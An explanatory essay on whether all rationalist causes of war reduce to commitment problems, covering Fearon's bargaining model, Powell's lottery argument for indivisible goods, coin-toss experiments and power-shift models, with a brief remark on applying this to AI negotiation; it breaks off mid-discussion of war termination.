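# Whether all rationalist causes of war reduce to commitment problems

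## Why costly war is a puzzle, and Fearon's three answers

The bargaining theory of war, a body of work in political science, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two parties want the same thing, often territory, and can divide it by agreement or by force. Fighting kills people and destroys property, so the parties end up sharing less than they had at the start. Both would have been better off with a deal that gave each side what it could expect from the war and spared them the destruction. The inefficiency puzzle is the question of why rational parties fight anyway.

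Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that this way of thinking has displaced an older one in widely used textbooks. The older view held that states went to war because they wanted something and expected the gain to justify the cost, so the analyst's job was to find the motive. But motives are common, and most pairs of states, including some with real conflicts of interest, do not fight each other.

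James Fearon, a political scientist then at the University of Chicago, established the framework for the newer view in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He set aside two kinds of explanation he considered important in practice: leaders misjudge the costs of war through bias, or they collect the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. That left the hard case, in which each side acts as a single rational party and bears its own losses.

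Several familiar explanations don't solve this puzzle. Fearon agreed that under anarchy, with no world government to punish aggression, nothing stops states from using force. But that doesn't explain why they would choose a war that leaves both worse off than a settlement would. Nor is it enough to say that states fight when they expect to gain more than they lose, because a state can expect to gain from a war and still expect to gain more from a deal.

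### The bargaining range

Suppose two sides dispute a good worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, side 1 wins the whole good with probability p, side 2 wins it otherwise, and each side loses something in the fighting. Let p be 0.5 and let each side's loss be 0.1, in the same units as the good. Side 1 can then expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war, and so can side 2. Together they expect 0.8 from a good worth 1, because the fighting destroys 0.2.

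Side 1 therefore prefers any share above 0.4 to war. So does side 2, which gets more than 0.4 whenever side 1's share is below 0.6. Any split that gives side 1 between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both sides than war, and these splits make up the bargaining range. In general, the range runs from p − c₁ to p + c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the two sides' costs of war, so its width equals the total cost.

A change in the balance of power shifts the bargaining range but does not eliminate it. If side 1 would win with probability 0.8, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9, so side 1 gets a better deal, but there are still deals that both sides prefer to war. The costs c₁ and c₂ are measured relative to the stakes. When two states see little to win from each other, these costs are large even if neither state expects much damage, and the range is wide. The range is narrowest when both states value the prize highly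 and expect little damage from fighting.

War needs explaining even when both sides expect to profit from it. Slantchev (2005) gives an example in *Lecture 7*, an introductory lecture on the causes of war. Two states dispute territory worth $10 billion. The first would win with probability 65% at a cost of $2 billion, and the second with probability 35% at a cost of $1 billion. Their expected returns from fighting are $4.5 billion and $2.5 billion, so both expect to gain. But those returns add up to only $7 billion, so dividing the territory peacefully would leave another $3 billion for the two states to share.

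Fearon needed three assumptions for this result:

- There is some true probability that side 1 would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently.
- Neither side likes gambling for its own sake, so neither would turn down a certain half of the good for a coin toss over all of it. Fearon doubted that many leaders had broken this condition, with Hitler as a possible exception.
- The two sides can split the good at any point they like.

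Suppose also that side 1 makes one final demand and knows everything about side 2. It demands 0.6, the most that side 2 will accept, and side 2 concedes, so there is no war. To explain war between rational parties, we have to show why they would fail to reach a deal like this one.

### Fearon's three answers

Fearon's first answer is hidden information (also called private information) together with a reason to misrepresent it. Leaders know things about their own forces and willingness to fight that the other side does not. He insisted on both conditions because ignorance alone cannot explain a war. If both sides would gain from clearing it up, they could just talk.

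The same goes for disagreements about who would win. If each side in the model were certain of victory, each would demand at least 0.9 and no split could satisfy both. But rational parties with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, a principle Fearon took from the game theorist John Harsanyi. If their estimates differ, at least one of them must know something the other does not, which leaves the question of why they do not share what they know.

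The second answer is a commitment problem, in which a deal better than war exists, but one or both parties would have reason to break it later and no one can enforce it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather both lived in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Neither is hiding anything, and each distrusts the other's promise because he knows what the other wants. Fearon found the same structure in three international situations: a large advantage to striking first, a power shift (a change over time in what each side could obtain by fighting), and a dispute over territory that would make its holder stronger.

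The third answer is issue indivisibility. Some goods may not split at all, or may split in only a few ways. If side 1 must get everything or nothing, its share is either 1 or 0, and neither lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Fearon accepted this logic but found the answer "less compelling than the first two", mainly on empirical grounds. States usually argue over many things at once, so they can concede on one issue in exchange for a gain on another. They can also pay cash. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and as late as 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. If an issue does have only two outcomes, the parties could take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid wars between families.

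Slantchev's example of a disputed territory shows how a payment can make a settlement possible when the stake itself can't be divided. The $10 billion territory consists of an oil well worth $8 billion and a river worth $2 billion, with desert in between. Whoever gets only the river would rather fight. But if the weaker state takes the river plus a tenth of the oil profits, it has $2.8 billion against the $2.5 billion it expects from war, and the stronger state keeps $7.2 billion. Slantchev adds that leaders sometimes call a stake indivisible as a bargaining tactic, since a leader who can persuade the other side that compromise is impossible may get the whole prize. But in the talks to end the Korean War, the two sides could not agree whether prisoners should be free to refuse to go home, and Slantchev could see no way to split that question.

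Fearon did not deny that states often fail to find these middle solutions. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and two candidates could in principle have reigned in alternate years. Spain would never have accepted this, but because of domestic politics and convention more than anything indivisible about the throne itself. Fearon mentioned random allocation only briefly. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, built on it to argue that even a truly indivisible good leaves a bargaining range, because both sides would prefer a costless lottery to a war with the same odds.

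### An unknown cost of fighting

Hidden information is the hardest of the three to understand without numbers. Suppose p is still 0.5 and side 1's cost is still 0.1, and side 1 makes a single demand that side 2 must accept or fight. Side 1 no longer knows side 2's cost of fighting, which is 0.3 with probability 0.7 and 0.1 with probability 0.3. Game theorists call these two possibilities side 2's types. The high-cost type expects 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 from war and will give up as much as 0.8 of the good to avoid it. The low-cost type expects 0.4 and will give up no more than 0.6.

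| Side 1 demands | High-cost type | Low-cost type | Side 1's expected payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | accepts | accepts | 0.60 | 0% |
| 0.7 | accepts | fights | 0.61 | 30% |
| 0.8 | accepts | fights | 0.68 | 30% |
| 0.9 | fights | fights | 0.40 | 100% |

Demanding 0.8 gives side 1 a 70% chance of getting 0.8 and a 30% chance of a war worth 0.4 to it, for an expected value of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. The safe demand of 0.6 brings exactly 0.6. Any demand in between is worse than 0.8, because the low-cost type refuses anything above 0.6 and the high-cost type would accept 0.8. So side 1 demands 0.8 and accepts a 30% chance of war.

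The gamble is worthwhile for side 1 if the probability that it faces the high-cost type is above a cutoff. *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) gives this cutoff as the sum of the low cost and side 1's cost, divided by the sum of the high cost and side 1's cost. Here that is 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. Side 1 puts the probability at 0.7, well above the cutoff.

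Side 1 knows the odds and chooses the risk, which is why Slantchev separates this mechanism from wars that start by mistake. The two sides also agree about their relative strength, since both put side 1's chance of winning at one half. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had argued that wars usually begin with a disagreement about relative strength, and Fearon used a model of this kind to show that they need not. The war is still wasteful, because side 1 and the low-cost type expect 0.4 each from fighting, while an even split would have given them 0.5 each. Averaged over both types, the gamble destroys 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 of the good. Side 1 gambles anyway because it gains 0.08 on average, at side 2's expense.

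Side 1 learns from a refusal that it faces the low-cost type, and it might then want to lower its demand to 0.6. But if side 2 expected a lower second demand, the high-cost type would refuse the first one as well. Fey and colleagues analysed a version in which side 1 can keep bargaining after a refusal, and found that behaviour approaches that of the single-demand game as the losses from delay become small.

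### Why side 1 does not believe side 2

Side 2 cannot prevent war simply by telling side 1 what its cost is. Suppose the low-cost type truthfully announces that its cost is 0.1. If side 1 believed this, it would lower its demand to 0.6 and there would be no war. But the high-cost type can make the same announcement. If believed, it would keep 0.4 of the good instead of 0.2, and it faces no penalty for lying. Both types therefore say whatever brings the smaller demand, so side 1 learns nothing from the announcement and still demands 0.8.

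Fearon proved a general version of this. He let side 2 make an announcement that costs nothing, and looked for equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In every equilibrium where side 1 does not pick its demand at random, the demand and the risk of war are the same as if side 2 had said nothing.

A state can show its resolve more convincingly than with words by doing something that a state less willing to fight would not do, such as mobilising troops or publicly staking its leaders' reputation. Fearon worried that such signals often work because they create a real danger of war, so sending one may raise the risk it was meant to remove.

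In Fearon's reading of the July 1914 crisis, Russia's warning made little impression on the Germans because they expected Russia to talk tough whether or not it meant to fight. A week before the fighting began, Russia's foreign minister told Germany's ambassador that Russia would not stand by if Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia or moved troops against it. Three days before hearing this warning, the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

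Parties also have reasons to hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about this, and Japan would have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it.

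There is less evidence for hidden strength as a cause of war than this case might suggest. Fearon admitted that he knew of no clear instance in any crisis where leaders lowered their estimate of their chances of winning because the other side stood firm, though they often revise their view of its willingness to fight. An unknown cost of fighting, as in the example above, is probably more realistic than hidden strength.

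### Three causes, two, or one?

Fearon promised "three defensible answers" but wrote on the next page that there are "really only two ways" to explain war between rational states. He left out indivisibility because he doubted that it mattered much in practice. Powell also arrived at "two, not three", but because he held that indivisibility is a commitment problem. In his view, the parties have no means of binding themselves to the result of a lottery. Lake and Wan still list three causes, and Slantchev lists at least four, adding the cost of staying armed in peacetime.

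AI researchers have adopted the two-part classification. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) cites both Fearon and Powell and divides failures of cooperation between self-interested agents into information problems and commitment problems. The number of causes has practical importance in AI because engineers can choose which abilities to build. If every cause reduces to a commitment problem, giving AI systems a reliable way to make binding commitments might be enough to keep them from fighting.

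That hope rests on two claims, that indivisibility reduces to commitment problems and that hidden information does too. Powell made only the first. He treated informational problems and commitment problems as two separate approaches, just as Fearon had called them "distinct mechanisms". Readers can easily conflate the two claims. For example, *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?* (Johnson 2026), a guide for military readers, credits Powell with the view that the fundamental cause of wars is an inability to commit in a shifting international scene. A reader who misses the qualifier about a shifting scene could take that to cover every war.

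A person can accept the first claim and reject the second. In the worked example, the second claim is that the two sides run a 30% risk of war because they cannot make some promise, and that they would stay at peace if they could make it, even if side 1 still did not know side 2's cost.

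## Indivisible stakes as a failure to commit to a lottery

Powell's argument that indivisibility is a commitment problem starts by describing war over an indivisible good as a lottery. One side will end up with all of it, and nobody knows beforehand which one. Because fighting destroys part of the prize, Powell asked why the two sides would not hold the same lottery without fighting.

### The costless lottery

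Suppose side 1 and side 2 dispute a territory worth 1 that must go whole to one of them. Side 1 would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value whoever won. (In the earlier examples, each side lost a fixed amount by fighting, but here war destroys part of the prize, as in Powell's model.) Side 1 expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from war, and side 2 expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Any peaceful award gives one side nothing, so that side would rather fight.

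Now suppose they draw lots, with a 60% chance for side 1 and a 40% chance for side 2. This is a costless lottery, which awards the good with the same odds as war but without the destruction. Side 1 expects 0.6 and side 2 expects 0.4, each a quarter more than from fighting.

The odds of the draw don't have to match those of war. Side 1 prefers a draw to war if its chance of winning the draw is more than 48%, and side 2 does if its own chance is more than 32%. Both sides therefore prefer to war any draw that gives side 1 a chance between 48% and 68%. This is a bargaining range over odds instead of shares, and its width is again the 0.2 that war would destroy.

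A fair coin toss falls inside this range, but it would not if side 1 were much stronger. With an 80% chance of winning, side 1 would expect 0.64 from war and would reject a 50% chance of the territory. *Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and colleagues, 2014) models disputes in which the only alternative to conflict is a fair coin toss. In the model, parties agree to the toss when they are evenly matched but not when they are very unequal.

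Powell proved that, under complete information, for any way of fighting over an indivisible good, both sides would prefer some lottery. A fight gives each side some probability of winning and destroys some fraction of the good's value on average. A lottery with the same probabilities destroys nothing, so both sides expect to get more from it. The proof needs complete information because otherwise the two sides could disagree about who is likely to win, and no single lottery could match both of their estimates.

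### Why the loser would fight

Powell's explanation for why states don't settle wars this way is that neither side can bind itself to the result.

| | Side 1 | Side 2 |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| The draw, before the result | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| After side 1 wins the draw | 1 | 0 |
| After side 2 wins the draw | 0 | 1 |

Before the draw, both sides gain by agreeing to it. Afterwards the winner holds the whole territory, but the loser can still go to war. Accepting the result gives the loser 0, while fighting gives it 0.48 if it is side 1 or 0.32 if it is side 2. So the loser attacks unless the draw has changed the military odds. The draw is therefore pointless, because both sides can foresee a war with the same expected payoffs whether or not they hold it.

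A split of a divisible good would not need to be enforced. If the sides could divide the territory 0.6 to 0.4, each would hold more than it could expect from war for as long as the balance of power stayed the same. With a lottery over an indivisible good, both sides would willingly keep to the agreement only until they learned the result. After that, it would survive only if the loser could no longer choose war.

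Suppose each side deposits a bond with a third party and forfeits it if it attacks after the draw. With these numbers, side 1's bond must be worth more than 0.48 and side 2's more than 0.32 for the commitment to hold. States would need a third party that could hold deposits of this size and refuse to return them under pressure.

Powell compares the lottery to arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute can go to court, which is expensive, or to an arbitrator. If each firm's chances are about the same either way, both save money by choosing the arbitrator. But this works only if the arbitration is binding. If the losing firm can ignore the ruling or sue anyway, the firms have little reason to arbitrate.

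### Sides that like to gamble

The same argument works without Fearon's assumption that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Suppose the two sides can divide the territory, but each values a share at its square, so that half the territory is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. In a war, side 1 has a 60% chance of holding 0.8 of the territory, which it values at 0.64, so the war is worth 0.384 to it. To give up that chance, it would want a guaranteed share of about 0.62. Side 2 values the war at 0.256 and would want a guaranteed share of about 0.51. These demands add up to 1.13, which is more than the whole territory, so no division satisfies both.

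The costless lottery satisfies both sides because it is worth 0.6 to side 1 and 0.4 to side 2, well above what each expects from war. Powell credits Fearon with pointing out, in private correspondence, that the argument extends to risk-loving states, so Powell counted their wars as commitment problems too. Fearon had already classed a large advantage to striking first as a commitment problem, and Powell also held that such an advantage leaves deals that both sides prefer to war.

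### Where Powell stops

After classifying indivisibility as a commitment problem, Powell distinguished commitment problems from information problems by asking whether the sides would still fight if they had complete information. They would not in a purely informational problem, where hidden information is the only reason for fighting, but they would in a pure commitment problem. He expected many real wars to combine the two.

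He did think that scholars relied too heavily on information. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After a few years of fighting, the two sides usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well, so it is hard to see what they could still be hiding. He also pointed to Britain in the 1930s, which was unsure at first how much Hitler wanted and became more willing to fight as it learned more. In the standard informational models, learning the answer would have led to a deal. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East.

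These cases show at most that hidden information does not cause every war. Powell set hidden information aside only to study commitment by itself, and wrote that doing so should not be taken as discounting informational explanations. His lottery argument assumes complete information, so it cannot show that wars caused by hidden information are really failures of commitment.

Fearon suggested to Powell that there might be another cause of war, a failure of coordination. In some games where neither side is hiding anything, peace and war are both stable outcomes, and if war occurs, each side fights only because it expects the other to. Powell thought this explanation was weak without a good theory of why the parties would end up in the outcome that is worse for both.

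### Holy places, national claims and long horizons

Powell was writing against a growing literature that treated indivisible stakes as common and important. Part of it concerns holy places. Hassner's *War on Sacred Grounds* studied disputes over Jerusalem and over Ayodhya in India, where rival Hindu and Muslim claims ended in the destruction of a mosque in 1992. In *holy places*, a summary of his research, he argues that sacred sites are indivisible because of how believers experience them. He writes that coexistence "is only possible where it matters the least", at small folk shrines.

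Payment does not seem to help either. Dumper's *Managing Contested Holy Sites* contrasts holy sites with mineral deposits and farmland, which the parties to a conflict can exchange, divide or pay compensation for. If this contrast is right, Fearon's usual remedies for indivisibility are unavailable for holy sites.

The anthropologist Richard Sosis accepts much of this for temples and cemeteries, but not for sacred land. He argues in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* that a temple has clear boundaries, while a believer's idea of a holy land is abstract and may bear little resemblance to the ground in dispute. Negotiators may therefore still be able to divide the ground, even though the idea must stay whole. From 1972, successive Israeli governments proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel. Yet governance passed to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993, and Israel dismantled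 its settlements there in 2005. If Sosis is right, indivisible stakes are mostly buildings and small sites, not whole territories.

Stacie Goddard, a political scientist, traces indivisibility to the bargaining itself. In a passage quoted in the Duck of Minerva blog post *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009), she calls indivisible territory "a social construct" and a contingent outcome. She argues that this outcome depends on how the parties justify their claims. A leader may choose a justification because it helps in bargaining, then find that it rules out recognising the other side's claim. Monica Duffy Toft, who has explained ethnic violence by the indivisibility of homelands, doubts that the origin matters much. According to Sosis, she argues that a stake people have made indivisible causes the same trouble as a naturally indivisible one, unless people can easily change their minds about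 it.

Powell can accept nearly all of this. Hassner, Goddard and Toft explain why the parties can't split the good. His argument starts from the assumption that they can't, and it works the same way whether the obstacle is physical, religious or political. To challenge his argument, they would also need to explain why the parties fight over the good when they could draw lots for it.

Toft also wrote about long time horizons, which might supply such a reason. A movement that thinks in centuries may regard the losses from one war as trivial compared with permanent possession. Suppose a war destroys as much value as the territory yields in two years. That is a fifth of the total for sides that look ten years ahead, as in the example above, but only 2% for sides that look a hundred years ahead. With the longer horizon, war is worth 0.588 to one side and 0.392 to the other, compared with 0.6 and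 0.4 from the draw.

The lottery is still better than war, but only slightly, and the side that loses it now has more to gain by fighting. Long horizons therefore make the commitment problem harder to solve, but they eliminate the lottery's advantage only in the limit, as the losses from war become negligible relative to the prize.

Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020), in *Stall Wars*, dispute the idea, which they attribute to Toft, that bargaining fails because both sides are patient. In their model a war takes time, and each side holds part of the disputed good while it lasts. Two equally patient sides can always find a peaceful division, and war requires a difference in patience. This is good evidence that patience alone does not cause war. But the sides in the model can divide the good as they like, so the result does not show what patience does when the good is indivisible. For indivisible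 goods, they follow Powell in arguing that a weighted coin flip would solve the problem, but that the promise to honour it is not credible.

### Parties who reject the draw itself

Powell's argument faces a harder case when a party would refuse the lottery even if someone could enforce it. A believer may think it sacrilege to toss a coin for a holy site. A government that has told its citizens that a province is theirs by right may be unable to let a lottery decide who gets it.

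Lotteries have a reputation for fairness. *From Choice to Chance?*, a philosophy paper, notes that many authors think a rescuer who can save only one of two people must give them equal chances. Those two people have equally good claims, whereas each side in a dispute over a holy site may believe that it has the only valid claim. A lottery would treat the two sides' claims as comparable.

Suppose each side regards having the matter decided by lot as a loss in itself. If side 1's loss is 0.15, a draw with a 60% chance of winning is worth only 0.45 to it, less than the 0.48 it expects from war. Better odds can make up for this. With a 65% chance, the draw is worth 0.5 to side 1, and side 2, if it has no objection to lots, still gets 0.35 against 0.32 from war. But if the two sides' losses add up to more than 0.2, the value that war destroys, no odds can make both sides prefer the draw. If war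 would destroy only 2%, as in the case of the hundred-year horizon, total losses of just over 0.02 are enough to rule out a draw.

If the good is indivisible and both payments and lotteries are unacceptable, the dispute is not a commitment problem. There is no deal that both sides prefer to war, so binding commitment would not help. The parties' preference about procedures outweighs the cost of war.

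Powell can reply that if the parties care this much about the procedure, their war wastes nothing that an acceptable deal would have saved. The case then poses no inefficiency puzzle, so it is not a counterexample to his list of solutions. But even a mediator who could enforce any agreement perfectly could not stop this war. Powell's conclusion that indivisibility is a commitment problem is therefore limited to parties who care only about who gets the good and how much of it survives, and some of the people who fight over holy places probably care about more than that.

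Outside observers can't easily tell whether a leader who rejects an unenforced lottery objects to lotteries or expects the other side to cheat. The leader's response to an offer of real enforcement would show which, but states rarely get such an offer.

Parties may also reject a coin toss but accept another procedure whose result is just as uncertain. Powell's argument needs only a procedure with suitable odds that is much less destructive than war, such as a tribunal. Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, mention two older possibilities. Armies sometimes agreed to decide a battle by single combat between two champions. The oracle at Delphi, on one account, promoted cooperation among the Greek city-states even though its answers were random.

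Religious authorities might be able to make such a procedure respectable. Hassner, writing on the 1979 hostage crisis in Mecca, stresses the value of cooperating with the authorities who interpret the law on fighting at holy sites. But Dumper reports that a senior cleric in Jerusalem lost hope of reaching an accommodation with his counterparts and concluded that clerical input was an obstacle.

### Do people abide by a coin toss?

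Kimbrough and colleagues tested whether people honour a random settlement that nobody enforces. They recruited 198 students at a private American university and put them in pairs that stayed together for 30 rounds. In each round the pair disputed a prize of 100 francs, worth one dollar, which only one of them could have. A computer provisionally awarded the prize by tossing a fair coin, and each participant then chose whether to accept the result.

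If both participants agreed to the toss, the winner took the prize. If either refused, they fought for it by buying lottery tickets at one franc each. Each participant's chance of winning equalled their share of the tickets, and neither got back what they had spent.

In such a fight, participants who cared only about money would each spend 25 francs for an even chance at 100, an expected gain of 25 francs. The loser of the toss gets nothing by accepting the result, so standard theory predicts that the loser will always refuse, just as the loser of Powell's draw goes to war for a payoff of 0.32 or 0.48.

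The experiment had three versions. In one, the computer always tossed the coin. In another, it did so only if both participants chose to see the toss, which was free. In the third, they also had to choose it, and each paid 5 francs if both did. These are the results for rounds 5 to 29:

| Version | Both chose the toss | Loser accepted the result | Pair avoided conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic toss | – | 58% | 54% |
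| Optional and free | 71% | 61% | 41% |
| Optional, 5 francs each | 26% | 78% | 20% |

Most losers in every version accepted, although they could have fought, which clearly contradicts the standard prediction. But around 40% of losers in the two free versions refused, which is a high failure rate for a peace agreement.

The pairs also had a reason to cooperate that parties to a single dispute would lack. A loser who accepts the toss gives up 25 francs on average, but one later round in which both accept the result makes up for this, because each participant can then expect 50 francs instead of 25. In strict theory this should not work, because everyone knew which round was the last and had no reason to cooperate in it. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. In practice, people often cooperate until the end is near. The researchers saw behaviour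 change near the end and left the last round out of their analysis, though they report similar results with other cutoffs. The experiment is thus better evidence about rivals who will meet again over small stakes than about a state that stands to lose a province for good.

Losers who had paid the 5-franc fee accepted the result more often, but so few pairs paid it that conflict became more common overall. The researchers favour the explanation that paying signals a willingness to cooperate, and that people who don't intend to honour the toss stay out. They also considered whether people see a result as more legitimate when they have chosen the procedure themselves. If so, losers should have accepted more often when the toss was optional and free than when it was automatic. The acceptance rates were 61% and 58% respectively, which was not a significant difference.

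Some pairs avoided waste another way, by spending little on fighting. In the version with the fee, five pairs never used the coin in these rounds and fought every time, but each pair spent less than 10 francs a round in total. That left each pair with more than 90 francs a round, when 90 was the most it could have made by paying for the toss and accepting it.

A related experiment, *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict*, tested what happens when participants can make binding commitments. One participant could offer the other a payment to settle the dispute. Binding offers reduced conflict, as the theory predicts, but 30% of the people who received one rejected it. Distrust can't explain the rejections, because the offers were binding. The recipients may have thought the offers unfair.

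## Power shifts, and how wide the idea of a commitment problem is

The loser of Powell's lottery goes back to war because it can still win by force what it lost in the draw. Sides that can divide a good however they like face a similar problem when the military odds change over time, because a deal that suits both today may not suit the side that later grows stronger. Powell put such power shifts at the centre of his account of commitment problems.

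Suppose two sides share a territory that yields an income of 1 in every period. The rising side would win a war today with probability 0.3, but a war in any later period with probability 0.7. A war permanently destroys a fifth of the income, and the winner keeps the rest. Both sides value income next period at 0.9 times the same income now (a discount factor of 0.9), so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

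If the declining side attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6, which leaves 2.4 for the rising side. If it waits, it can get at most the entire income of 1 this period. From the next period, the rising side could get 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 by fighting and won't accept less, so the declining side can keep at most 4.4, which is worth 0.9 × 4.4 = 3.96 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 3.96 = 4.96, which is less than 5.6, so the declining side attacks.

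| | Rising side | Declining side |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Waiting, at best for the declining side | 5.04 | 4.96 |
| Binding promise: 0.34 a period to the rising side | 3.4 | 6.6 |

Both sides would do better if the rising side could promise to take only 0.34 of the income in every period, forever. The rising side would then get 3.4 and the declining side 6.6, each 1 more than it would get from war. The rising side would gladly make this promise today.

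The rising side would break the promise one period later. Keeping it would still be worth 3.4, but by then the rising side could get 5.6 from a war. It might not have to fight, because the declining side would expect only 2.4 from war and would give in to a demand for 0.56 of the income or more. The declining side attacks because neither side is hiding anything and it knows exactly what the rising side will want later.

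The declining side is only 0.64 short of what it would need to stay at peace. In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell notes that access to capital markets or outside aid can ease the problem. If a foreign bank lent the rising side a little over 0.64 to hand over to the declining side at once, there would be no reason for war. But the bank would have to trust the rising side to repay.

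### The inefficiency condition

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Write M₁(t) for what the rising side can secure by force in period t, M₂(t) for what the declining side can secure, B for the value of the whole stream and δ for the discount factor. The most that the rising side can credibly offer in period t is all of today's income, plus whatever it will not be able to take by force tomorrow:

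1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]

The declining side fights if M₂(t) is larger than this. Since B equals 1 + δB, rearranging gives what Powell calls the inefficiency condition:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left-hand expression is the one-period shift in what the rising side can secure by force, and the right-hand expression is the bargaining surplus, the amount the two sides save by not fighting. War follows when the shift is larger than the surplus. In the example, the shift is 0.9 × 5.6 − 2.4 = 2.64 and the surplus is 10 − 8 = 2, so the best offer falls short by 0.64.

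A smaller rise would make a deal possible. If the rising side's chance of winning rose only from 0.3 to 0.6, the shift would be 1.92, and the declining side could get as much as 5.68 by waiting.

A slower rise can also prevent war. If the rising side's chance of winning went from 0.3 to 0.7 in even steps over three periods, the declining side could take the whole income for three periods and 0.44 of it afterwards, which is worth 5.92, more than the 5.6 from war. But if the rise took two periods, waiting would bring at most 5.46, and the declining side would still attack, even though neither step is large enough to meet the condition. The condition is therefore sufficient for war but not necessary.

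Powell found the same structure in other people's models of coups, long civil wars and political parties that lock in bad policies. It is less clear whether real shifts in power are often large enough. Powell admits that the condition seems to require a very large shift, and that a side that sees its power declining can usually offset some of the loss by spending more on arms. The best statistical evidence he reports comes from American state politics. A party that expects to lose the legislature but keep the governorship can protect its policies by giving the governor a line-item veto, and Rui de Figueiredo found that parties tend to do this. But majority rule means that losing a few seats can shift power a lot in a legislature, and there is no similar rule between armies.

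Fearon and David Laitin studied a random sample of 30 of the 139 civil wars that had started since 1945 and found that changes in foreign support for one side were associated with the end of the fighting. Most of these changes did not seem to result from events in the war itself. This suggests that sudden power shifts do happen, though the evidence is about how civil wars end, not how they begin.

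In these models the declining side starts the war, while the rising side has reason to wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that weak but rising states also sometimes go to war, and cite Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Germany may be a weaker counterexample than it looks. Powell reports that Hitler told a conference in November 1937 that Germany's relative strength would peak in 1943–45, so he expected it to decline afterward. But Germany attacked Poland well before that expected peak.

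### First strikes and strategic ground

Powell used the condition to connect the three commitment problems that Fearon had described separately. The example above illustrates one of them, preventive war, in which a side fights now because it expects to be weaker later. The other two arise when striking first brings a large advantage and when the disputed territory would make its holder stronger.

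With a first-strike advantage, each side's odds of winning depend on who attacks first. Suppose two evenly matched sides dispute a good worth 1, war would reduce its value to 0.8, and whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.65. Striking first is then worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. Each side would want at least 0.52 to hold back, and the two demands add up to 1.04, more than the good is worth. If the attacker's chance were only 0.6, striking first would be worth 0.48 and an even split would satisfy both sides.

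Powell argues that power shifts in this case even though neither side's army is growing, because a side that chooses to talk gives the other side the chance to strike. In the example, this raises the other side's chance of winning from 0.35 to 0.65. If the sides are patient enough, the inefficiency condition holds whenever the first-strike advantage rules out every split.

With strategic territory, each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967. Fearon showed in 1996 that a state will fight early to avoid losing its territory piece by piece only if a concession would shift the odds of winning a war sharply, as losing a mountain pass or a river might. If each small piece of land changes the odds only slightly, the stronger state keeps making demands that leave the other just willing to concede,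 and they never fight.

In Fearon's model, a jump in power of any size can lead to war if the sides are patient, which would make nearly every river a possible cause of war. Powell found that this depends on who sets the terms. When the state that is gaining ground makes the demands, it takes the whole surplus from peace and leaves the other state none, so even a small jump can lead to war. When the state that is losing ground makes the offers, it keeps the surplus, and the jump has to be larger than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, the jump has to be larger than 25 percentage points. For very patient sides, 25 points is also the smallest jump that guarantees a preventive war or rules out every split through a first-strike advantage.

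### How such a war could end

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that large, rapid power shifts are not sufficient for war. If a commitment problem causes a war, the fighting should remove the problem, or the two sides would have no more reason to trust a settlement than they had at the start. Destroying one side would remove it, but by Leventoğlu and Slantchev's count, 67 of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended short of total military victory. Because commitment problems seemed unable to explain how such wars end, the political scientist Erik Gartzke had concluded that every rationalist explanation of war needs hidden information, the reverse of the thesis that every cause is a commitment problem.

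Leventoğlu and Slantchev built a model in which neither side hides anything and war consists of a series of battles. In their main example, the two sides start with resources of 30 each and dispute a prize worth 12. Each battle costs each side 1 and has an 18% chance of making one of them collapse, in which case the other takes everything left. If both fight, each is equally likely to collapse. If one attacks while the other holds back, only the one holding back can collapse. The sides can agree on any division before each battle, but either can still attack afterwards.

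The two sides fight 12 battles and make peace in the thirteenth period if neither has collapsed by then. A surprise attack gives the same battlefield advantage in the thirteenth period as in the first, so that advantage alone can't explain why they fight. But by the thirteenth period the fighting has shrunk the total from 72 to 48, so there is less to win by surprise.

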